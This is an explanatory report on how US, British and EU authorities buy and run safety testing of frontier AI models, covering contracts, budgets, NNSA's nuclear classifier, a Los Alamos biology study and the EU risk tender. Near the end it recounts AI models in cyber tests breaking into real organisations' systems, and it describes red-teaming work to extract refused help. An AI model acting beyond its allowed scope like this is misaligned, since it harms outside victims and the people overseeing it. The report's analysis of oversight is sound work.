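On 20 November 2024, 27 days after NSM-25, the US AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence
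- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chaired the taskforce. Members were to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. NIST did not name the ten laboratories, but the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced that it was one of them. It sent a research psychologist and the head of its investment in generative AI. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

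NIST has not announced a budget or a testing staff for TRAINS. The taskforce seems mostly to help the center find the right expert in another agency, which is useful because few people are qualified. It also gives those agencies a regular way to comment on the center's tests.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers gave the taskforce's members more scope for testing. According to NIST, the agreements "support testing in classified environments" and let evaluators from across government take part. Nuclear testers, like biology testers, need model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers often supply.

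The agreements are not public, so "support" could mean a duty to deliver a model or only a willingness to discuss doing so. The difference matters because a computer on a closed classified network can't reach a developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to install the model's weights inside the secure facility. Developers guard the weights of their best models as closely as anything they own.

### Contractors inside the laboratories

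The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and outside organisations run 16 of them. The government owns the buildings and equipment, sets the mission and pays the operator's costs plus a fee, while the operator employs the scientists. The staff of Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, work for Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. So when NNSA asks Los Alamos to test a model, it is also outsourcing the work.

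FFRDC status makes using a national laboratory different from hiring Deloitte or SecureBio. An FFRDC gets access to government secrets and plans that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must avoid organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other work or interests that could bias its advice, and it may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts. The relationship is also more durable. When Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff and all of the facilities stayed, whereas Gryphon's team moved to Deloitte three weeks after its British contract ended.

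Battelle is one of the five companies with a basic ordering agreement for chemical and biological tests, and it also runs PNNL and part-owns the operator of Los Alamos. CAISI could therefore reach Battelle's experts through a competed order or through the Energy Department. The two routes would differ in price, conflict-of-interest rules and the amount of public information, even if some of the same people did the work.

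### How the money moves

The Energy and Commerce Departments agreed in 2024 to work together on AI testing. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) explains that the laboratories may lend technical capacity and expertise to NIST, and lists classified chemical and biological evaluations as a priority. Such a memorandum normally sets out intentions without transferring money, so CAISI needs a separate order for each paid job.

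Under the Economy Act, CAISI would first have to conclude that no commercial firm could do the job as conveniently or cheaply. That is easy to show for a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, but harder for ordinary biology questions because CAISI now has five suppliers for them. The laboratory then writes a proposal with a cost estimate. An Energy Department official checks that the job fits the laboratory's mission, does not disrupt the department's programs and does not take business from private firms. Once both agencies have signed the order, CAISI pays the Energy Department, which adds the money to its contract with the laboratory's operator.

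The laboratory charges what the work costs, including salaries, equipment and a share of its overheads, and the Energy Department usually adds an administrative fee of about 3%. Hiring a laboratory this way can be quicker than a tender, but there are no rival bids to compare the price with, as with DSIT's direct awards. CAISI also bears most of the risk if the work takes longer than planned. Its total budget is $10 million a year, so it can't afford many such jobs.

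Agencies can also avoid the transfer if each pays for its own people, as a taskforce like TRAINS allows. NNSA has its own nuclear mission and budget, so CAISI doesn't necessarily have to pay for nuclear tests. But the agency that pays also decides what to do first. Outsiders can see little of either arrangement, because orders between agencies don't normally appear in the public databases of contracts with companies.

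### The nuclear classifier

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, seven months before TRAINS existed. NNSA experts tried to make the model reveal information that could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. The pilot ran until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about eight months earlier, in June 2024.

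NNSA and Anthropic do not appear to have published what the testers found, but the work led to a tool they could describe. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign. To test the classifier without using customers' chats or NNSA's secrets, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

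FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. Since these were 3.8% of all the prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% would still have a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of 80 benign prompts.

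In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear technology is innocent, so a false-alarm rate of even 1% could produce far more false alarms than real cases. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic during a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second program, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

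Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for Britain's Taskforce and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard. She is right that 96% accuracy at recognising dangerous questions does not measure how well Claude could answer them. NNSA may know from its red-teaming, but it has not said. But a model could be dangerous without having seen a secret document, for example by combining public facts in a way that a beginner could not. The classifier may also help Anthropic find users who are trying to build a bomb.

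The project shows how a government can divide such work. NNSA did the parts that required its secrets, supplying the threat knowledge and checking the labels, and Anthropic did the engineering. But NNSA now has some stake in the classifier's reputation. If it later tests a version of Claude that the classifier protects, it will partly be testing its own work.

A dispute over other uses of Claude then put the relationship in doubt. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the president ordered agencies to phase out its technology within six months. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of the company's technology. It is unclear whether NNSA's tests continued. CAISI seems to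 have tested an Anthropic model that June, so it evidently kept some access. Under NSPM-11, agencies that cut off a company for breaking the administration's AI policies can also make exceptions of up to a year for testing. Even so, an agency that is phasing out a company's products is in a poor position to ask the company for its next unreleased model.

### The Los Alamos biology study

OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos in July 2024 that relied more on laboratory facilities than on secret information. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written questions. Los Alamos planned to give both experts and novices access to GPT-4o, which could use camera images of their equipment to give spoken help with problems. Participants would do harmless stand-in tasks, such as putting foreign genes into a cell, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. The researchers would measure how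 much the model improved the participants' task completion and accuracy.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described the outcome almost a year later. Nonexperts guided by an AI model learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, and to purify the insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' skills for good purposes and possibly for malicious ones.

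The summary did not report how many people took part, how many succeeded or how a group without the model performed, or mention the experts in the original plan. Making insulin in *E. coli* is also a well-known procedure from the 1970s, and some novices might have managed it with a textbook and enough time. A government therefore can't tell from the result how much the model added. The result also seems to conflict with the other 2025 experiment, in which models gave novices no measurable advantage in biology laboratory work. Both results could be right, because the tasks and the models' advice may have differed, but the summary gives too little detail to compare them.

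Los Alamos paid for the study from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, the part of its budget that it can spend on research it chooses. OpenAI contributed models and explained how they work. This arrangement is better for independence than if OpenAI had paid for the study. But OpenAI presented the study as part of its own safety work, so public money covered some of the cost of testing a company's product, and the public got a one-page summary.

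### The laboratories as customers

The relationship went beyond testing in August 2025, when NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Staff across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models regularly for hundreds of purposes.

Other developers want similar relationships. In late 2025 Anthropic described how Claude could draw on fifty years of Energy Department research under the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. NNSA asked companies how they might help it develop AI on classified systems, with replies due in January 2026. Congress had already given the Energy Department $150 million to build scientific AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*.

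The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes defence FFRDCs as outside assessors and argues that these centers have no stake in whether a model passes. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, which is an advantage over a supplier like Scale AI. But a laboratory can depend on a developer in other ways. If Los Alamos found that an OpenAI model gave useful help with a weapon, the government might restrict a tool that many of the laboratory's scientists use every day. The laboratory also needs OpenAI's goodwill to get the next model early.

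There is no evidence that Los Alamos has softened a finding, and the partnership probably helps with testing too. OpenAI's models are already on Venado, on a classified network, so the weights no longer have to be brought into a secure facility. NNSA says it will use the machine for work on guardrails against biological threats, among other subjects. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by having Livermore check Los Alamos's results, since the two laboratories have long reviewed each other's weapon designs. The check would be more convincing if the reviewers did not use OpenAI's models themselves.

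The partnerships also create a security risk. CSIS points out that AI companies' unreleased models are attractive to foreign spies, and that much of the joint work happens on less protected systems around the classified networks. Someone who broke in to steal a model might also find information related to nuclear weapons, or the US might mistake commercial theft for an attack on its nuclear program. Testing adds to this risk when it requires moving an unreleased model to another site.

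### Queues and competing missions

NNSA's own account suggests that it can't yet test models quickly. When it applied to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, it said that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund approved $28.4 million, starting in December 2025, about eight months after the Energy Department's deadline for a first 30-day evaluation. The money also has to pay for wildfire tracking and a tool for assessing radiation accidents, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. NNSA has so far committed $7.8 million across the three projects, and the fund does not list the share for AI.

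The laboratories also have much larger AI projects to staff. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The whole Genesis Mission is worth $5 billion, about 176 times NNSA's entire award from the modernization fund. These projects need many of the same AI specialists and computers as model testing, and a laboratory director has reason to put them first.

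The government has also given the NSA the main role in classified testing. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a secret benchmark for cyberattack abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the government to ask for early access. In August, the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

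Nuclear testers may benefit if the NSA passes models on to them. But the order asks developers for access up to 30 days before a model goes to its first outside users. If NNSA needed the full 30 days that NSM-25 allowed, the developer would have no time left to fix anything. The NSA also selects models for their cyber abilities, so a model that fell below its threshold could still need a nuclear test. Such models are probably rare, since models that are very good at one science or engineering task tend to be good at others.

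The case for using the laboratories is strong for nuclear weapons despite these delays, because hardly anyone else can write the questions or grade the answers. NNSA could save time by preparing its questions in advance and automating the grading inside the secure facility, as planned in NSM-25. The case is weaker for biology, because commercial suppliers can do most of the unclassified work and have fewer competing duties. Cleared scientists could then concentrate on whether the results matter for real threats. Secrecy is also easier to justify for nuclear tests than for biological ones. For example, Los Alamos could have published the number of people in its insulin study without helping anyone make a weapon.

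### Britain's laboratories

In February 2025 the British government said AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess risks from frontier AI. The laboratory is part of the Ministry of Defence and its scientists are civil servants, so AISI does not need to go through a private operator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs Britain's warheads, had a private operator until the ministry took it back in 2021. It is unclear how many people either laboratory provides for AI testing, who pays for them, or whether Britain tests AI models for nuclear risks as NNSA does.

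Britain's largest public award to a laboratory for AI testing is for unclassified work. In January 2026 DSIT chose the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. It costs about £2.6 million a year, as much as all ten of the early Taskforce and AISI contracts combined. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the center will research how to evaluate AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and create new testing tools. It will also share knowledge with international partners and help companies develop and check their own testing products.

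This was another direct award, and DSIT again cited an absence of competition "for technical reasons". The claim is more plausible here than for some of the early contracts, because a country usually has only one national measurement institute. DSIT also owns the company that runs the laboratory. But DSIT published its intention to make the award at 10:39 on 7 January and the award itself 31 minutes later. Rivals then had until 16 January to object before DSIT could sign. Work was not due to start for another ten weeks, so DSIT could have given them longer.

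The center could help AISI judge whether the tests suppliers provide under its other contracts are any good. Better methods for estimating error or comparing graders would make it easier to check work from Deloitte or Rethink Priorities. The center's tasks conflict somewhat, because the laboratory will help firms build testing products while also researching what counts as good practice. Products from firms that had worked with the center might match its recommendations better than other products do.

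## The European Commission's six-part tender for risk assessment

The European Commission has no weapons laboratory to consult on nuclear questions. In 2025 it invited bids to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the first of six lots in a tender worth €9.08 million in total. Unlike AISI and the US center, the Commission can fine developers, so its contractors may have to produce evidence that a company's lawyers will challenge in court.

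### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act gives the Commission increasingly intrusive powers over providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers follow the rules. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The text of Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, mentions alerts from the Act's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, as a particular reason to start an evaluation.

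Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land explains.

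A model's high score on a biology test is therefore not an offence in itself, but it could justify a request to reduce the risk, and a provider that ignored the request could be fined. The score could also be evidence that the provider's own risk assessment, which the Act requires for the most capable models, was poor.

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission chose its contractors before it had the power to order anyone to hand over a model. A separate regulation on how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

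### Six lots and the known winners

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May 2025. This seems to have been an early notice, because the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* said interested organisations could sign up for further details. Bids were due on 25 August. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

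The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025). The winners may have agreed to lower prices.

| Lot | Budget | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
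| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (named first), TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6. Support for agentic evaluations | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The number of organisations that bid for each lot is also unclear, which makes the prices harder to judge. Competition can vary widely between contracts. Deloitte's British chemistry contract drew three bids, while Rethink Priorities' cyber contract drew 18.

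SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts, worried that the tender would go to the "same standard consultants" who win such work because they know the paperwork. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner. The known results are mixed. A nonprofit specialising in AI safety leads Lot 1, while Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot with a Dutch research institute, a group that audits algorithms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

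FAR.AI announced its award on 2 February 2026, but the work had probably begun by then. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) dates that project's first meeting to January and its end to late 2028. Getting from the first notice to the start of work thus took eight to nine months. DSIT's full chemistry tender took about six months, and NIST took about eleven to go from market research to its first chemistry and biology order.

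The Commission bought three years of work, whereas NIST bought only the option to order work. The contractors had about seven months to prepare before the enforcement powers began.

The Lot 1 budget averages €600,000 a year over three years, or €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations involved. The full yearly amount would pay for about two specialists, based on IFP's estimate of what they cost in the US. DSIT set aside well over half the value of the whole EU tender just to recruit study participants through Prolific. The Commission can probably get good risk models and sets of questions for its money, but not many large laboratory studies.

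### What the contractors have to do

The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists much the same tasks for each of the five risk lots, although their scope varies:

- hold workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- develop new tests that are private to the Commission
- fit existing public tests into the same framework
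- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
- provide complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods

The Commission's tender covers more of the evaluation process than any single British or American contract. Deloitte wrote questions and provided experts for AISI but, as far as DSIT's notices show, did not help decide which results should cause concern.

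Ownership is also clearer in the second task than in the British notices. If a test is private to the Commission, the supplier should not be able to sell it to a developer, though how well this works depends on the contract's wording.

The design of the reporting template affects how officials read a result. If the form has a box for whether the model crossed the threshold, an official may treat the contractor's tick as the conclusion. A form with fields for the score, its margin of error and the reasons it might be wrong leaves more for the official to decide.

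Unlike the other lots, Lot 6 has a contractor supply software, help with cloud computing, and methods for testing models as agents, which use tools to take a series of actions. The European Commission has cited this lot as an example of how it may address the risks of AI agents. Lot 6 may also be the most useful for overseeing the other lots, because AI Office staff may be able to use the software to rerun every supplier's tests, as AISI can with tests written for Inspect.

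Technopolis Group's team will also design a "technical compliance toolkit" for sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination and threats to free expression. People disagree more about what counts as harm in these areas than they do about the harm from a virus. Technopolis earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. That experience should help the company write relevant tests, but the company may be slow to notice a risk that the Code overlooked.

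### Lot 1 from risk model to finding

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes each organization's role in Lot 1. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, contributes AI safety research and red-teaming. SecureBio, which also has an agreement with the US center, covers biological threats. SaferAI, which DSIT had hired a few months earlier to review AISI's methods, covers governance and risk modelling. Of the subcontractors, GovAI works on threat models, Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Equistamp on test engineering.

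Here is how they might produce a finding. The numbers are invented.

The consortium and the AI Office hold a workshop about an attacker with some biology training who wants to grow a known virus. They divide the attempt into four stages and estimate the attacker's chances of completing them without AI at 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of overall success. The participants recommend, and the AI Office accepts, that a model should cause serious concern if it raises this chance to 2%.

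SecureBio then supplies questions about the second and third stages, where most attempts fail. According to SecureBio (2026), its work includes adapting established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and writing new ones to fill gaps. It also calibrates the models' performance against human experts' performance. Equistamp could build the software that runs the questions, while FAR.AI's red-teamers try to get the model to give help it would normally refuse.

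Suppose the model does better than the experts at both stages. The consortium still has to estimate what those test scores mean for the attacker. If it judges that the model would double the chance of success at the second stage and triple it at the third, the overall chance rises sixfold to 3%. This is above the threshold, so the consortium reports its scores, methods and estimate to the AI Office.

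The result depends heavily on that last estimate. If the consortium had judged that the model would multiply the chance at the third stage by 1.9 instead of 3, the same test scores would have given an overall chance of 1.9%, just below the threshold. An uplift study could replace some of this judgement with data, but it would cost much more.

The established tests let the Commission compare a new model with older ones straight away, but developers may already know these tests well. SecureBio also handles quality assurance, so the AI Office should have someone else check a sample of SecureBio's new questions.

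The nuclear part of the lot will probably be the thinnest. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and there is no indication that the consortium has access to French nuclear secrets. The consortium can test whether a model collects and explains public information, but it probably can't grade an answer about weapon design as the NNSA can.

### Contractors who set thresholds and run tests

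The same consortium may thus help to choose a threshold, write the test, run it and report that a model has failed. The consortium suits each job, because people who understand how attacks fail are also the right people to write questions about them. But together the jobs give it a lot of influence over a result that could cost a company hundreds of millions of euros.

Contractors could have an incentive to favor either a low or a high threshold. They provide red-teaming and uplift studies on request, so if the Commission pays for each request separately, a low threshold that many models cross could bring them more work. A contractor that hopes to work for developers might prefer a high threshold. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced a contractor.

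Honest mistakes seem more likely than bias. For example, a flaw in SaferAI's way of combining probabilities could affect the threshold, the choice of questions and the interpretation of the score. A second team might find the flaw if it started from scratch, but not if it only reran the questions.

Under the Act, the Commission and its AI Office formally decide whether to evaluate a model, whether to request access, what measures to ask for and whether to impose a fine. The tender describes the contractors' role as "technical assistance", and the AI Office takes part in the workshops. A contractor's threshold has no legal force unless the Commission adopts it.

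EU law also limits how much the Commission can delegate. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, the Court of Justice held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to an outside body, but not wide discretion. Under that rule, a contractor could count a model's correct answers but clearly could not decide how large a chance of an epidemic Europe should accept, because that is a political choice. Setting the thresholds falls between these two tasks, so the AI Office should be able to show that it considered alternatives and had its own reasons for the number it chose.

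The AI Office needs staff who can disagree with a contractor. It employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. If cybersecurity is the unit's main strength, it can probably check the cyber lot better than the biology lot. It can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model.

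McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The Commission wants, among others, specialists who can develop benchmarks, run evaluations and assess chemical and biological risks. The new staff will start on one-year contracts, which can be extended to a total of six years, but the outside contractors already have three-year contracts. Unless the Commission extends most of the staff contracts, the contractors may come to know more about the tests' history than the officials who supervise them.

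### What a provider could challenge

Suppose a provider refused the Commission's request to reduce a biological risk, and the Commission proposed a fine. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, about 33 times the budget of the entire tender. The company could easily spend more on challenging the test than the Commission had spent on building it.

Under the AI Act, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before deciding on a fine. The new regulation covers written observations, access to the Commission's file and the protection of confidential information. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

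The provider's lawyers might first object on procedural grounds that the Commission should have asked for more documents, because the Act allows an evaluation to assess compliance only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This argument would be weaker if the Commission had opened the evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, because that condition does not apply to such evaluations.

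Providers could also challenge the threshold. The AI Act does not define an acceptable chance of a biological attack, and the Code of Practice lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider could argue that it had followed its published criteria and that the Commission was punishing it for missing a secret target written by consultants. The Commission's case would be stronger if it were based on what the provider had failed to do, with the threshold used only as a reason to look more closely.

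The provider could also challenge the test itself, claiming that the questions did not resemble a real attack, that the graders made mistakes or that the red-teamers used a version of the model that no customer could buy. EU courts leave the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete. Full records of every prompt, answer and grade would help the Commission much more than a summary from its contractor.

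Those records create a conflict between fairness and secrecy. A company can hardly defend itself against a test it has never seen, but showing it the questions means they are no longer private. In biology, the file might also contain dangerous information. The Commission could let only the company's outside lawyers and experts read the questions, under a promise of secrecy, as it sometimes does with business secrets in competition cases. It could also keep a second set of questions in reserve, so that each case would use up only one set. It has to plan for either option while the contractors are still writing the questions.

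Testing the wrong version of a model could also undermine a case. To test a model without its safeguards, the Commission would need the provider to give it access. The draft of the new regulation allowed it to ask for model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS, a law firm. A provider would probably object strongly if six outside organisations could use the weights.

### Independent experts and ordinary contractors

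Experts the Commission appoints under Article 92 must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. When the Commission recruited the panel, it required candidates to declare their interests and not to be employed by or under contract to a provider, either when they applied or during their term.

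It is unclear whether winning a tender makes a company an independent expert of this kind. The new regulation has its own rules for selecting and appointing experts, which did not exist when bidding closed in August 2025. They were still in draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared in April 2026, about three months after the contractors began work. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* notes that the draft set criteria for experts' independence.

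If SecureBio writes questions and AI Office staff run them, the staff are carrying out the evaluation, and SecureBio probably doesn't need an appointment. But if FAR.AI's red-teamers test a model in the Commission's name, they are doing the work Article 92 describes, so a provider could ask whether the Commission had appointed them properly and whether they met the panel's standard. On a strict reading, SecureBio could fail that standard because it also works for developers, but the Commission could still buy its questions.

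Ordinary procurement rules also offer some protection. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* (2025), a chatbot tender from the same department, required bidders to declare that they had no conflicting interests. The department probably required the same here. But a declaration made in August 2025 would need updating, because a supplier can take on a new client at any time in three years.

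For now, the safest division of work would be for contractors to build the tests and officials to run any that might support a fine. That would also address much of the worry about contractors both setting thresholds and reporting results. But it would take a lot of staff time, and officials can't easily replace an outside laboratory in an uplift study.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are the step before an evaluation and do not require a contractor to test the model.

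In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during testing. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

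In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. One possible defence is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the agents were running on unreleased models, the Commission may have to link the incidents to a model that was on sale in the EU.

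There is no public sign that the Commission has used a contractor's test in this investigation, or that it had fined anyone under these rules by early December. The main evidence will probably be the companies' own logs and safety records, which the AI Office can request without outside help. The contractors for cyber offence and loss of control could still help with a narrower question, such as whether a reasonable test before the incidents would have revealed that the models might behave this way. They could try to reproduce the behaviour on a closed network if the companies provided the same models and software. If a standard test easily revealed the behaviour, the companies would find it harder to argue that they had assessed the risk properly.

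## Irregular, a testing firm with developers and a government as clients

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests it ran with Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins during Irregular's tests of their models. Irregular has also worked for AISI, at first under the name Pattern Labs, so the British government shared a supplier with the companies whose models it tests.

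### What AISI bought

Pattern Labs first worked for AISI in early 2024, under a direct award eventually worth £293,151. A larger contract followed on 17 September 2024. Contracts Finder (2024) lists it as a call-off worth £459,875, lasting six months with an optional three more. It had a closing date for bids, so DSIT probably held a mini-competition. If so, this was one of ten competed contracts for AISI between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, together worth up to about £17.2 million. DSIT took 103 days from the closing date to the award, the same time it later took for Rethink Priorities' cyber exercises.

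Pattern Labs was to provide a research team to work on safeguards. The team would look for new ways to get harmful help from frontier models, and for defences against those methods. It would deliver reports, code and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. PublicTechnology, a news site about government technology, reported that the models included Meta's Llama 2 and those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The team had a month to agree a plan with AISI, after which it would deliver results continuously and meet an AISI researcher once a week.

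AISI could redirect the work every week, which is useful because an attack that worked last month may no longer work. As with the Gryphon and FutureHouse contracts, DSIT's notice does not specify who would own the results. Pattern Labs was already offering on its website to help AI labs stop people from misusing or stealing their work, so it might have been able to sell the same knowledge to both AISI and the labs.

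Pattern Labs changed its name to Irregular in 2025. It gave DSIT an address in Delaware, but Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) describes it as Israeli. It continued to work with AISI after the contract ended in June 2025. In March 2026 AISI published a joint study with Irregular, which found that recent models show their full hacking ability only when evaluators let them process a lot of text per task.

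Irregular tests models for developers before release. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a typical job involves running thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and takes 48 to 72 hours. Developers in a hurry to release a model need that speed, but it leaves little time to check a complicated test environment before each run.

### Break-ins during four developers' tests

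The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, each set in a made-up company's simulated network. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In a few runs, a model attacked a real organisation's systems as if they were part of the exercise.

Anthropic found the problem first. It searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) describes that incident as separate from the one at Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July.

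| Developer | Break-ins disclosed | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | One | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | One | Irregular says it told all the labs in late July | 5 August, from a news report that Meta confirmed |
| Google | Three | Irregular says it told all the labs in late July | 18 September, from a news report that Google confirmed |

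Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and Google's happened in May. By the developers' own counts, there were eight break-ins. Irregular said that several customers' models had attacked the same website, so there may have been fewer than eight victims. The count may also have grown, because Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular, reports that Anthropic raised its figure to four incidents on 9 September.

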